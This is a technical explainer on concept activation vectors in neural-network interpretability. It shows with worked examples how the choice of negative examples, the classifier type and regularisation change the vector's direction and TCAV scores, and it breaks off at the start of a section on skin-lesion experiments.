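# How negative examples shape concept activation vectors

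## Concept activation vectors and where counterexamples enter

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that represents a concept a person would recognise, such as "striped" or "red". Researchers use CAVs to test whether a trained network relies on a concept when it makes a decision, for example whether stripes make an image classifier more likely to answer "zebra". Earlier explanation methods mostly produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to a single prediction. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) repeats the common criticism that these maps show where the evidence is in an image but not what the network detected there. CAVs are an attempt to provide that missing information.

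To make a concept activation vector (CAV), an analyst gathers examples of the concept and a second set of examples to contrast with them, then fits a simple classifier that separates the two sets by the activity they cause in the network. The CAV points from the second set towards the first.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018, introduced the method and most of its vocabulary. Its experiments used GoogLeNet and Inception V3, which are old image classifiers, and the results are now more useful as illustrations of the idea than as evidence of how well it works. The method was appealing partly because it was convenient. The concept did not have to be one of the network's class labels, nobody had to retrain the network, and for some concepts 30 pictures from an image search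 engine were enough.

### Activations as points in a space

A neural network processes an image in layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit outputs a number, its activation, for a given input. The activations of a layer's *m* units, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, which can also be seen as a point in *m*-dimensional space. Photos of a zebra and a kettle correspond to different points. Kim and colleagues studied convolutional networks in which the units form a grid with several channels at each position, so they flattened the grid into a single list of width × height × channels numbers.

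The chosen layer divides the network into two parts. The lower part, *f*, turns an input *x* into activations *f*(*x*). The upper part turns those activations into one raw score, or logit, per class, and *h* is the part that computes the zebra logit. A CAV is specific to its layer, so "striped" has a different CAV at every layer, and these can give conflicting results. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in a synthetic dataset where the concept "cross" seemed to favour a class at one layer and count against it at the next.

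A linear classifier is about the simplest rule for sorting points into two groups. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. In an imaginary layer with two units, the rule might be to call a photo striped if 4*a*₁ + 3*a*₂ is greater than 10, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two activations. The points where the sum is exactly 10 form a straight line, the decision boundary. With three units the boundary is a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane. The weights make up a vector, (4, 3), called the boundary's normal, which is at right angles to the boundary and points to the striped side. Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.8, 0.6), which has the same direction and a length of 1.

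### The original recipe

Kim and colleagues explain the method with stripes and zebras. The analyst collects a positive set of photos of striped objects, which don't have to be zebras or come from the network's training data. The analyst then collects a negative set, for which Kim and colleagues suggest "a set of random photos". The analyst runs both sets through the network, records their activations at the chosen layer, and trains a small linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, leaving the network unchanged. The CAV for "striped" at that layer is the vector normal to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the positive side.

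A review by Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, puts the same step as a formula. Give every positive example the label *y* = 1 and every negative example the label *y* = 0. The CAV is then the vector *c* that, together with an offset *b*, minimises

Σ *L*( *y*ⱼ , *f*(*x*ⱼ) · *c* + *b* ),

where *L* is a penalty for misclassification and the sum runs over all the examples in both sets. Apart from the choice of which set gets the 1, nothing in the formula singles out the positive set as the one that defines the concept. A striped cushion and a random photo of a harbour each contribute a term.

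These classifiers seldom separate the examples perfectly, and Nicolson and colleagues put their usual accuracy at 80–95%. Kim and colleagues used accuracy on held-out images as a rough sign of which layers represent a concept. Their classifiers separated colours well throughout the network, but separated objects and people better in the later layers.

Random photos were a practical choice because they are easy to obtain, as Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) explain in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. Somebody has to find and label the concept examples, and a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50. Random images need no labels, so anyone can draw as many as they like from a large unlabelled pool.

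The method has changed little since. Analysts vary the type of classifier, and some use no classifier and instead subtract the mean activation of the negatives from that of the positives, as *ConEx* (2026) does. All these variants still need both positive and negative examples.

### From a direction to a score

A CAV by itself only describes how the network represents its inputs. To connect it with a decision, Kim and colleagues defined the conceptual sensitivity of an input *x*:

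*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*( *f*(*x*) ) · *v*.

Here *v* is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and ∇*h* is the gradient of the class score, which lists, for each unit in the layer, the rate at which the zebra score changes as that unit's activation rises. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It gives the rate at which the zebra score changes when this photo's activations move a tiny step along the CAV. Geometrically, as Li explains in a textbook chapter (*Detecting Concepts*), the sensitivity is positive when the gradient and the CAV are less than 90 degrees apart and negative when the angle is wider.

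The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the fraction of a class's inputs whose conceptual sensitivity is positive. The example below uses the imaginary two-unit layer again, with the CAV (0.8, 0.6), five photos of zebras, and invented gradients.

| Zebra photo | Gradient of the zebra score | Dot product with the CAV | Conceptual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 | 2.2 |
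| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.8 − 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | −1.6 + 0.6 | −1.0 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 + 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | (3, −2) | 2.4 − 1.2 | 1.2 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8. By the usual reading, a score near 1 means the concept pushes inputs towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes them away, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. Schnoor and colleagues describe the procedure as a vote in which each zebra photo counts as a yes or a no. Photo 2 counts the same as photo 1, although its sensitivity is eleven times smaller. Kim and colleagues knew that their score ignored magnitudes and mentioned that one could use a measure that included them.

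*TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the Captum software library, applies the method to GoogLeNet, using 120 images of stripes, sets of 120 random ImageNet photos, and 50 photos of zebras. It replaces the plain gradient with an averaged version, but the counting is the same. At three layers, and with either of two random sets as negatives, "striped" scored 1.0 or 0.98, meaning that sensitivity to the concept was positive for all 50 zebra photos or for 49 of them.

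### Three jobs for counterexamples

A TCAV analysis uses images that do not represent the concept under study for three different purposes, but people tend to call all of them "random" or "negative" examples.

One use of negative examples is to train the CAV. Every CAV requires a negative set, even if the analyst never sees it. *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, from the Google research group PAIR, demonstrates PAIR's analysis tool LIT on a model that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative in sentiment. The user selects the 28 sentences that contain "acting", "actor" or "actress", leaves the box for a negative set empty, and gets a score of about 0.91 for positive sentiment. The classifier that produces the CAV still had to separate those 28 sentences from a negative set, which the user did not choose.

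The negative set can also represent a rival concept, which produces a relative CAV. In the film-review example, the user puts sentences with "actor" on one side and the same sentences with "actress" on the other, and finds no significant effect on the predicted sentiment. This tests whether swapping one word for the other matters, rather than whether mentions of actors matter. Yeh and colleagues likewise say that relative CAVs help to find which of several concepts matters most to a model, but are less suited to finding whether a concept matters at all. The original paper's best-known result, the importance of stripes for zebras, appears in a figure that shows relative scores. For such comparisons, Kim and colleagues describe building the negative set from the competing textures, such as dotted and meshed images when the concept is stripes. A reader who remembers only the general method could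 easily assume that the negatives were random photos.

Finally, counterexamples supply a baseline. Kim and colleagues warned that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV, and that this CAV produces a score. Analysts therefore repeat the training with many random sets and test whether the concept's scores differ significantly from chance. Many also train random CAVs, which separate one random set from another, and compare the concept's scores with theirs. In the 2018 paper, "dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet, but Kim and colleagues discarded the result as spurious because it failed the test. In PAIR's example, "music" fails the same kind of test.

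The roles are easy to confuse because the same set of images often fills two of them. In Captum's zebra analysis, one set of random photos serves as the negative examples for "striped" in one run. In the next run, that set replaces the concept images, and a different set of random photos serves as the negatives.

### One name, two sets

Researchers call a CAV trained on striped images and random photos "striped", although both sets of images determine its direction. Nicolson and colleagues point out that naming CAVs this way means assuming that the label describes completely and accurately what the vector encodes.

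In the Captum run, each layer has two scores, one for "striped" and one for the random set, and they sum to 1. Where "striped" scores 0.98, for example, the random set scores 0.02. The second score is not a separate finding about the random photos, because the vector that points towards them is the vector that points towards the stripes with its sign reversed, so a photo that counts towards one score counts against the other.

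Suppose we keep the same network and examples of stripes but use a different negative set, which tilts the boundary and gives a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), about 16 degrees from the old one. The gradients for the five zebra photos stay the same, since they depend only on the network and the photos. But the sensitivity of photo 2 goes from 0.2 to −0.2, the other four keep their signs, and the TCAV score drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

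PAIR gives the example of a "stripes" set in which all the images happen to be T-shirts, so the resulting vector may partly represent T-shirts. PAIR advises using plain T-shirts as the negatives, so that the classifier can't separate the two sets by garment.

I think the original method left a great deal of freedom in choosing negative examples, because the paper's wording contains a gap.

 

Kim and colleagues define a CAV as the normal to a boundary between examples with the concept and examples without it. In their practical instructions, they allow random photos as the examples without the concept, and they don't tell readers to check those photos for it. For the concept of stripes, a random set may well include a striped shirt or a pedestrian crossing. On the page for their code, they say a gender concept needs examples of "female, and something not female", which is closer to the definition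 than to the use of random photos.

Later papers specify the negative examples in different ways, though all of them name the vector after the positive set alone. Li asks for random images "without stripes", a condition that the original recipe does not state. Wenkmann and Garreau draw theirs uniformly from the training set, with no such condition. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trains its classifiers on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, while *ConEx* takes its negatives from image regions that show other concepts. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) summarizes the requirement as "negative examples (e.g., random images)".

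In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work largely overlooked this dependence, and they call the distribution of the non-concept examples "rather arbitrary". Nicolson and colleagues observed the dependence when they trained CAVs for medical concepts in images of skin lesions. They trained once with random images as negatives and once with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, and the two choices produced different patterns of similarity among the concepts. They concluded that the negative set can substantially affect a CAV, even though analysts design the positive set to represent the concept.

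## How the negative set determines the direction

Nicolson and colleagues found that changing the negatives changed their CAVs. The simplest way to compute a CAV is to subtract the average activation of the negatives from the average activation of the concept examples, so the result depends on the negatives' average. A CAV from a trained classifier also depends on how widely the negatives are scattered.

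### Subtracting two means

The difference-of-means vector is

*v* = *m*(positive) − *m*(negative),

where *m* stands for the mean activation of a set. If a new negative set moves the negative mean by some amount, *v* moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Whatever the two sets have in common on average cancels out, and whatever they differ in stays, whether or not it has to do with the concept.

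Suppose a layer has three units. The first measures the strength of stripes, the second how far a texture fills the frame, and the third how much the image looks like an outdoor scene. Real units rarely each measure one clear feature, but the arithmetic is the same. The positive set consists of flat close-ups of striped material, and its mean activation is (4, 5, 0). The analyst tries two negative sets.

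| Negative set | Mean activation | CAV for "striped" |
|---|---|---|
| Random photos | (1, 1, 3) | (3, 4, −3) |
| Swatches of other textures | (1, 5, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |

With random photos as negatives, the CAV points towards stripes, even more strongly towards textures that fill the frame, and away from outdoor scenes. Stripes account for 9 of the 34 units of its squared length. With other textures as negatives, the positive and negative examples both fill the frame and lack outdoor scenery, so those components cancel and only stripes remain.

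Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. These two CAVs use the same positive examples, but their cosine similarity is only 9 / (5.83 × 3), or 0.51, which is an angle of about 59 degrees.

Mixing the two negative sets gives a CAV between the ones each set gives alone. If half the negatives are random photos and half are texture swatches, the negative mean is (1, 3, 1.5) and the CAV is (3, 2, −1.5), midway between those two.

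The same arithmetic applies when some of the random photos contain stripes. If one in ten is a striped swatch like the positives, the negative mean moves a tenth of the way towards the positive mean. The CAV becomes (2.7, 3.6, −2.7), which is shorter but has the same direction as before. If one in ten instead shows a pedestrian crossing, with activations of (4, 1, 3), the CAV becomes (2.7, 4, −3). Its direction changes because the crossings share only their stripes with the swatches, so only the stripe component shrinks.

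### Why the spread matters as well

Most CAVs come from a trained classifier, whose boundary depends on the scatter of the examples as well as the means of the two sets. A gap between the means helps to separate the sets only if it is large compared with that scatter.

Suppose the random photos vary widely on the outdoor axis, because some show kitchens and others show mountains, so the variance is 9 on that axis and 1 on the other two. The gap of 3 on the outdoor axis is then one standard deviation, while the same gap on the stripe axis is three. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for building linear classifiers, corrects for this difference in spread by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix. That matrix contains the variance on each axis and a measure of how far each pair of axes varies together. If no axes vary together, the correction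 divides each entry by its variance, and (3, 4, −3) becomes (3, 4, −0.33).

The new direction separates the sets better. The mean of the random photos lies 3.3 of their own standard deviations from the mean of the striped swatches along the first vector, and 5.1 along the second. The correction turns the CAV by 27 degrees and nearly removes its outdoor component. It does not correct for frame-filling, on which the random photos vary little, so the result is still far from a pure stripe direction. Its cosine with (3, 0, 0) rises from 0.51 to 0.60.

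Correlations between units can give the CAV a component along an axis where the two sets have the same mean. In the earlier example with texture swatches as negatives, the difference of means is (3, 0, 0). If all three variances are 1 and the first two units have a correlation of 0.5, multiplying by the inverse covariance gives (4, −2, 0). Filling the frame now lowers an image's score for the concept, even though the two sets fill the frame equally on average. This improves classification, because subtracting some of the second unit's activation cancels noise that the two units share and raises the distance between the means from 3 standard deviations to about 3.5. But (4, −2, 0) is a worse description of stripes than the difference of means.

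Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) make this their main objection to classifier-based CAVs in *Navigating Neural Space*. They argue that linear classifiers pick up signals unrelated to the concept, which they call "distractor directions", because these help separate the positive examples from the negative ones. They propose a pattern-based CAV instead, which is the difference-of-means vector when the concept is either present or absent. In tests on two collections of medical images and one of artificial birds, they found that it matched the true concept direction more accurately than classifier-based CAVs did.

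Subtracting means protects against distractors that only vary within the sets, like the correlated noise above, but not against those that differ on average between the sets. In the three-axis example with random photos as negatives, the difference-of-means vector keeps the full −3 on the outdoor axis, while the classifier cuts it to −0.33. Which method comes closer to "striped" therefore depends on the negatives, and in this example switching to texture swatches helps more than switching methods.

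### A fixed concept set and unlimited negatives

An analyst could easily train a CAV with 50 striped swatches as positive examples and thousands of random photos as negative ones. The effect of this imbalance is easiest to work out for logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its weighted sum into a probability. Wenkmann and Garreau base their theory of CAVs on this case, starting from a statistical result in Owen's *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (2007).

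Owen proved that, under mild conditions, a classifier's weights settle at a finite limit as the number of negatives, *N*, grows, while its offset falls towards minus infinity, roughly as −log *N*. The CAV therefore need not degenerate even with 50 positives and a million negatives, where a classifier that always answers "not striped" is almost always right. In Owen's simplest example, there is one unit, the negatives follow a standard normal distribution, and the single positive example sits at 1. The weight is 1.57 with 10 negatives, 1.07 with 100 and 1.01 with 1,000, and its limit is 1.

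The limit has a neat description. Give every image in the background distribution a weight of *e*^(*β*·*x*), where *x* is its activation vector and *β* is a candidate for the classifier's weights. Images that lie further along *β* now count for more. The limiting *β* is the one that brings the weighted mean of the background exactly onto the mean of the positives, *x̄*:

*x̄* = E₀[ *x* *e*^(*β*·*x*) ] / E₀[ *e*^(*β*·*x*) ],

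where E₀ is an average over the background. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting.

Suppose a layer has only one unit, which outputs 1 for a quarter of the background photos and 0 for the rest, and averages 0.5 over the concept examples. To raise the background's mean to 0.5, the photos with a 1 must count three times as much as the others, so *e*^*β* = 3 and the weight *β* is about 1.1. If only a tenth of the background photos have a 1, they must count nine times as much, and *β* is about 2.2. The weight doubles with the same concept examples because the feature is rarer in the second background. In a layer with many units, changing the background affects some weights more than others, which changes the vector's direction.

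If the background is Gaussian, with mean *μ*₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀, tilting it by *β* shifts its mean by Σ₀*β* and leaves its shape alone. Setting the shifted mean equal to *x̄* gives

*β* = Σ₀⁻¹ ( *x̄* − *μ*₀ ).

This is the formula of linear discriminant analysis, except that it uses the covariance of the negatives alone. In the three-axis example it again gives (3, 4, −0.33), no matter how the striped swatches are scattered around their mean. Owen's result does not require the positives to be Gaussian or to have the same covariance as the background.

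In this limit, the direction depends on the whole distribution of the negatives but only on the mean of the positives. Owen tested this on real drug discovery data, with 608 active compounds and about 29,000 inactive ones, each described by six variables. Replacing all the active compounds with a single point at their mean barely changed the weights, apart from the offset, and the two classifiers' scores had a correlation of 0.9999. The experiment confirms the theory, but because a typical image layer has thousands of units, it doesn't show how many negatives a CAV needs before the limit is a good approximation.

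Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, describe the same limit in another way. Among all distributions with mean *x̄*, one is hardest to tell apart from the background, and the limiting weights are the best possible ones for separating the two. For a Gaussian background, this amounts to treating the striped swatches as random photos shifted to have mean *x̄*.

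They also show that the imbalance between the two sets depends on the penalty for misclassification. With the exponential penalty behind AdaBoost, a method of combining simple classifiers, the positives' scatter still affects the CAV even with unlimited negatives. If both sets are Gaussian, the formula then uses the average of their covariance matrices. If the striped swatches have a variance of 1 on every axis, the outdoor entry of the CAV becomes −0.6 instead of −0.33.

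Owen's limit exists only if the background surrounds the concept's mean, which requires some share of the background to lie beyond that mean in every direction. In Owen's example of a background that fails this condition, the negatives are spaced evenly between 0 and 1, and the two positives are at 0.5 and 2, with a mean of 1.25. No weighted average of numbers between 0 and 1 can equal 1.25, so the fitted weight keeps growing as negatives are added, from 2.9 with 10 negatives to 9.5 with 100,000.

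Neural networks could easily run into this problem because many set negative activations to zero. A unit can then be exactly 0 for every striped swatch and above 0 for some random photos. In that case, the concept's mean lies on the edge of the background, and no finite weight can bring the background's average for that unit down to 0. Wenkmann and Garreau consider the condition mild and say it generally holds in practice. But they illustrate it with a two-dimensional projection from a small network trained on census data, which is weak evidence for an image layer with thousands of units.

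### What the penalty changes

In practice, CAV software penalizes large weights, usually with an L2 penalty, (*λ*/2)‖*β*‖², where ‖*β*‖ is the length of the weight vector and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. When a layer has more units than images, a linear boundary can almost always separate the two sets perfectly. Logistic regression without a penalty then has no finite solution, because larger weights always fit a little better.

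The penalty also makes the weights easier to interpret. At the best fit, the derivatives of the penalised objective are zero, and rearranging them gives

*λβ* = Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ) *x*ᵢ − Σ *p*ⱼ *z*ⱼ.

The first sum runs over the positives *x*ᵢ and the second over the negatives *z*ⱼ, and *p* is the probability of "concept" that the classifier assigns to each image. The condition for the offset makes the total weights of the two sums equal, so a penalised logistic-regression CAV is thus a difference of weighted means. Each image's weight is proportional to the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. An image of a harbour that the classifier confidently rejects hardly affects the direction, while a close-up of a brick wall that it nearly accepts affects it a great deal.

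With unlimited negatives, the penalty stops the tilting early. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the reweighted background mean now falls short of the concept's mean by (*λ*/*n*)*β*, where *n* is the number of positives. For a Gaussian background, solving for *β* gives

*β* = ( Σ₀ + (*λ*/*n*) *I* )⁻¹ ( *x̄* − *μ*₀ ),

where *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty adds the same amount, *λ*/*n*, to the variance on every axis before the division. The table shows the effect on the example with random photos and variances of (1, 1, 9).

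| *λ*/*n* | Weights | Rescaled so that stripes = 3 | Angle from the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4, −0.33) | (3, 4, −0.33) | 27° |
| 1 | (1.5, 2, −0.3) | (3, 4, −0.6) | 24° |
| 9 | (0.3, 0.4, −0.17) | (3, 4, −1.67) | 13° |
| 99 | (0.03, 0.04, −0.028) | (3, 4, −2.78) | 2° |

As the penalty grows, the weights shrink and the direction returns to (3, 4, −3). In the second row, where *λ*/*n* = 1, reweighting changes the mean of the random photos from (1, 1, 3) to (2.5, 3, 0.3). The photos that count most already look rather like swatches, and hardly any of them show outdoor scenes. Subtracting the weighted mean from (4, 5, 0) gives the CAV, (1.5, 2, −0.3).

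In one of their experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau used settings that correspond to a penalty of *λ* = 0.25, 1 and 4. With 50 concept images, *λ*/*n* would lie between 0.005 and 0.08, which is negligible on an axis with a variance of 1. But a layer with thousands of units is likely to have many directions in which random photos barely differ, and there the penalty can outweigh the variance. A logistic-regression CAV from such a layer would divide by the covariance in directions where the random photos vary a lot and stay close to the difference of means where they vary little.

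The direction also depends on how the penalty is scaled. Glasserman and Li cite a result by Li, Bellotti and Adams, in *Issues Using Logistic Regression with Class Imbalance*, that the weights of penalised logistic regression shrink to zero as the number of negatives grows. This seems to contradict the non-zero limit above. The results probably differ because Wenkmann and Garreau sum the errors over all the images, so a fixed *λ* keeps its influence relative to the *n* positives. If one averages the errors instead, each positive counts for less as negatives are added, and the same *λ* comes to dominate. The weights then shrink to zero, but their direction approaches the difference of means. Analysts rescale a CAV to length 1 anyway, so they would still get a usable vector, though not the same one as with summed errors.

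CAVs can also be trained with a linear support vector machine instead of logistic regression, and according to Wenkmann and Garreau, the standard TCAV code does this by default. The machine's penalty for misclassification, the hinge loss, is exactly zero for any example far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Deleting all the random photos beyond that margin would not change the best-fitting CAV, so the direction depends on the few negatives that most resemble the concept.

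Wenkmann and Garreau also give a limit for this classifier as the number of negatives grows without bound, but it is hard to interpret. The code averages the errors over all images, so the fixed set of concept images drops out of their limiting formula. The remaining terms are minimized when every weight is zero, and a zero vector has no direction. This should not be a problem for an analyst who uses concept and negative sets of similar size, as in the Captum tutorial.

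In their experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau found that CAVs from different methods were very similar, while Pahde and colleagues found enough divergence to recommend changing the method. The Gaussian formula is consistent with both findings. Under it, the methods agree when the penalty is strong or when the background varies about equally in every direction, and they can disagree substantially otherwise.

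### CAVs as random vectors

Analysts commonly use equal numbers of positive and negative examples. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues focus on this balanced case and treat the CAV as a random vector whose distribution follows from the distributions of the concept and non-concept activations. They analyse two simple methods. PatternCAV, the pattern-based CAV of Pahde and colleagues, is the difference-of-means vector. FastCAV is the vector from the mean of all the examples to the mean of the concept examples.

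Let the non-concept activations have mean *μ*₁ and covariance Σ₁, and the concept activations mean *μ*₂ and covariance Σ₂, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ examples drawn from each. For PatternCAV,

mean = *μ*₂ − *μ*₁ and covariance = Σ₁/*n*₁ + Σ₂/*n*₂.

The first expression is the subtraction from the start of this section, applied to whole populations instead of samples. The second measures how much the vector varies from one draw to the next. The scatter of the negatives appears only in the second expression, so it adds noise to this type of CAV without shifting its average direction. In a trained classifier, the scatter also shifts the average direction.

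FastCAV has the same direction as PatternCAV, so its direction depends just as much on the negatives, even though it starts from the overall mean. In the three-axis example with equal numbers of swatches and random photos, the overall mean is (2.5, 3, 1.5), and the FastCAV is (1.5, 2, −1.5), half the PatternCAV of (3, 4, −3). Its covariance is a quarter as large, because halving a vector also halves its fluctuations. Schnoor and colleagues note that for unequal sets the factor is *n*₁/(*n*₁ + *n*₂). With 50 swatches and 450 random photos, the FastCAV would be 0.9 times the PatternCAV. Scaling both vectors to length 1 removes the difference.

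They also connect the two methods with ridge regression, which fits the labels +1 and −1 by least squares with an L2 penalty. When the penalty is strong, the covariance barely affects the solution, and for balanced sets the weights become proportional to the difference of means. In their synthetic data, the error rate of ridge regression approached that of the two simpler methods as the penalty grew.

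This last result requires equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because their version of ridge regression has no offset. Under a strong penalty, its weights are proportional to the sum of the positive activations minus the sum of the negative ones. With 50 swatches and 450 random photos, that difference is (−250, −200, −1350), so the vector meant to represent "striped" points away from stripes. With an unpenalised offset, the weights are again proportional to the difference of means.

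Schnoor and colleagues complain that the non-concept distribution is "rather arbitrary", and these formulas show how that choice affects the CAV. Drawing more negatives from the same source reduces Σ₁/*n*₁ and makes the CAV more repeatable, but it converges to *μ*₂ − *μ*₁, and *μ*₁ depends on the source the analyst chose. Their definition allows the non-concept examples to be any inputs that lack the concept, or even pure noise. In a test of their accuracy predictions, they trained a CAV for "blue" in an image classifier by contrasting blue images with random pixel values. The predictions were accurate, but a vector trained this way reflects every average difference between the blue images and random pixels, such as smooth surfaces and visible edges, as well as colour.

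## What kind of examples serve as negatives

Most analysts use random photos, photos labelled as free of the concept, or photos that resemble the positive set as negatives. A few use random pixels or no negatives at all. The table applies four of these options to the imaginary layer from the last section, whose three units measure stripes, frame-filling texture and outdoor scenery. The positives are again the striped swatches, whose mean activation is (4, 5, 0).

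| Negative set | Mean activation | CAV for "striped" | Cosine with a pure stripe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random photos, a quarter of them with stripes | (1, 1, 3) | (3, 4, −3) | 0.51 |
| Random photos without stripes | (0, 1, 3) | (4, 4, −3) | 0.62 |
| The same swatches with the stripes edited out | (0, 5, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
| None | (0, 0, 0) by default | (4, 5, 0) | 0.62 |

Removing the striped photos from the random set helps only a little. The bigger problem is that random photos aren't close-ups of fabric. Only the edited swatches solve that problem.

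### Random photos, foreign images and noise

Kim and colleagues suggested "random photos" without saying where they should come from. Nicolson and colleagues ask for random images like those the network was trained on. *FastCAV* (2025) also contrasts the concept examples with random images. A CAV trained this way points from an average image towards the concept examples, so it represents everything that distinguishes those examples from the average.

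A CAV can also encode the absence of other concepts. Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Elements, in which each image contains four coloured shapes. For the concept "red", the positives contained only red shapes, while the negatives were random images with shapes of any colour. The CAVs for different colours often had negative cosine similarities, so the vector for red also encoded "not blue" and "not green". They think this happens because the network encodes mutually exclusive colours in opposing directions.

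But the negatives alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a layer has separate units for red, green and blue. An all-red image gives (1, 0, 0) and the average random image gives (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so the difference-of-means vector for red is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). The vector for blue is (−⅓, −⅓, ⅔), and their cosine similarity is −0.5, even though this layer encodes the colours independently. If the negatives were colourless images that give (0, 0, 0), the cosine similarity would be 0.

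If the negatives come from a different source than the positives, the CAV also encodes the difference between the sources. Suppose an analyst wants a CAV for irregular blood vessels in photos of skin lesions and uses holiday photos as negatives. The classifier would separate the two sets almost perfectly because only one of them shows lesions. The CAV would mostly represent skin lesions in general, and the classifier's high accuracy would not be evidence that it had learned to detect irregular blood vessels.

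*Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) raises a similar objection about image format in ACE, an earlier method that finds concepts automatically by cutting up images of one class and grouping similar patches. ACE's concept examples are resized patches, but its random sets are complete images, so comparing the two may measure the effect of resizing instead of the effect of the concept. SPACE builds its random sets from patches of images from other classes and processes them in the same way as the concept patches.

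Pure noise is even further from a network's usual inputs. Besides their test with "blue", Schnoor and colleagues used noise as the negatives for "high frequency" in a small network that classifies time series. Noise contains no regular wave, fast or slow, so a slow wave may well fall on the same side of the boundary as a fast one. The CAV could then represent regularity more than high frequency. This did not interfere with their goal of predicting the classifier's error rate.

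### When the negatives contain the concept

The last section worked through two cases in which one random photo in ten showed stripes. More generally, suppose that a fraction *p* of the negatives show the concept. If these images look exactly like the positives, the difference-of-means vector becomes

*v* = (1 − *p*) ( *m*(positive) − *m*(clean) ),

where *m*(clean) is the mean of the negatives that lack the concept. Only the length changes, but rescaling the vector to length 1 does not undo all the damage, because the random error from using a limited number of images does not shrink along with the vector. With *p* = 0.5, the vector is half as long and at least as noisy, so the analyst needs about four times as many images for the same precision.

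More often, the contaminated negatives show the concept in other settings. If their mean is *m*(other), the vector becomes

*v* = (1 − *p*) ( *m*(positive) − *m*(clean) ) + *p* ( *m*(positive) − *m*(other) ).

Both sets in the second term contain the concept, so the difference between them consists mainly of other things. In the three-unit layer, suppose the clean photos have a mean of (0, 1, 3) and the contaminated ones, which show pedestrian crossings, have a mean of (4, 1, 3). The CAV is then (4 − 4*p*, 4, −3).

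| Share of crossings among the negatives | CAV for "striped" | Cosine with a pure stripe direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 4, −3) | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | (3.6, 4, −3) | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | (3, 4, −3) | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | (2, 4, −3) | 0.37 |
| 1 | (0, 4, −3) | 0 |

A few random negatives that contain the concept do little harm. But if the concept appears in most photos, as "sky" does in a collection of landscapes, most random negatives will contain it too, and the CAV could capture little of the concept.

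A trained classifier can be more sensitive to contamination than this. As the last section explained, a penalised logistic-regression CAV weights each negative by the classifier's predicted probability that it shows the concept. Suppose 10 of 100 negatives are crossings with a probability of 0.9 each, and the other 90 have a probability of 0.1 each. The 10 crossings then carry half of the total weight.

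Contamination also lowers the measured accuracy, because the test counts it as an error when the classifier correctly finds stripes in a "negative" photo. Suppose the test set has equal numbers of positives and negatives, a fraction *p* of the negatives have stripes, and the classifier accepts those negatives as often as it accepts positives. Its margin over the 50% expected from guessing is then multiplied by 1 − *p*. If a fifth of the negatives had stripes, a perfect stripe detector would score only 90%.

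Random images can also end up in the positive set. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) tests this by adding random images to 120 photos for "striped" and 75 for "steeple". This contamination should do less harm. If the added images come from the same pool as the negatives, they move the positive mean towards the negative mean, which on average shortens the difference-of-means vector but doesn't change its direction.

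### Negatives labelled as lacking the concept

Reliable labels prevent contamination, but the positive and negative sets can still differ in ways other than the concept. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) describes CAVs for chest X-rays, with studies that have a given label, such as cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), as positives and studies without it as negatives. The method adds the CAV to an X-ray's encoding, or subtracts it, and decodes the result into an image meant to show more or less of the condition. If patients with enlarged hearts are older on average, the CAV will partly represent age, and signs of age could change in the new image along with the heart.

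*Probing the Probes* tested how well a CAV can perform using such side differences alone, with ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object from the Broden collection. For "horse", the researchers first trained an ordinary CAV. They then ran its classifier on more images without horses and collected 50 that it mistook for horses. They trained a second CAV with these 50 images as positives and the original horse-free images as negatives.

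The second classifier was trained without any images of horses. Yet across the 148 objects, classifiers trained this way detected the real object in held-out images with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary classifiers. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a CAV represents its concept.

Much of the problem came from the backgrounds. The CAV for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, since streets are more common in photos with cars than in photos without them. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that lacked the object, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%. The unnatural look of the pasted images may explain some of this drop, but probably not most of it, because the accuracy of CAVs trained with outlines of the objects fell only from 63% to 59% on the same kind of images.

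### Two kinds of negatives for skin lesions

To compare random and concept-absent negatives, Nicolson and colleagues took a ResNet50 trained on ordinary photos and trained it further to recognise melanoma in the ISIC 2019 collection of skin-lesion images. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

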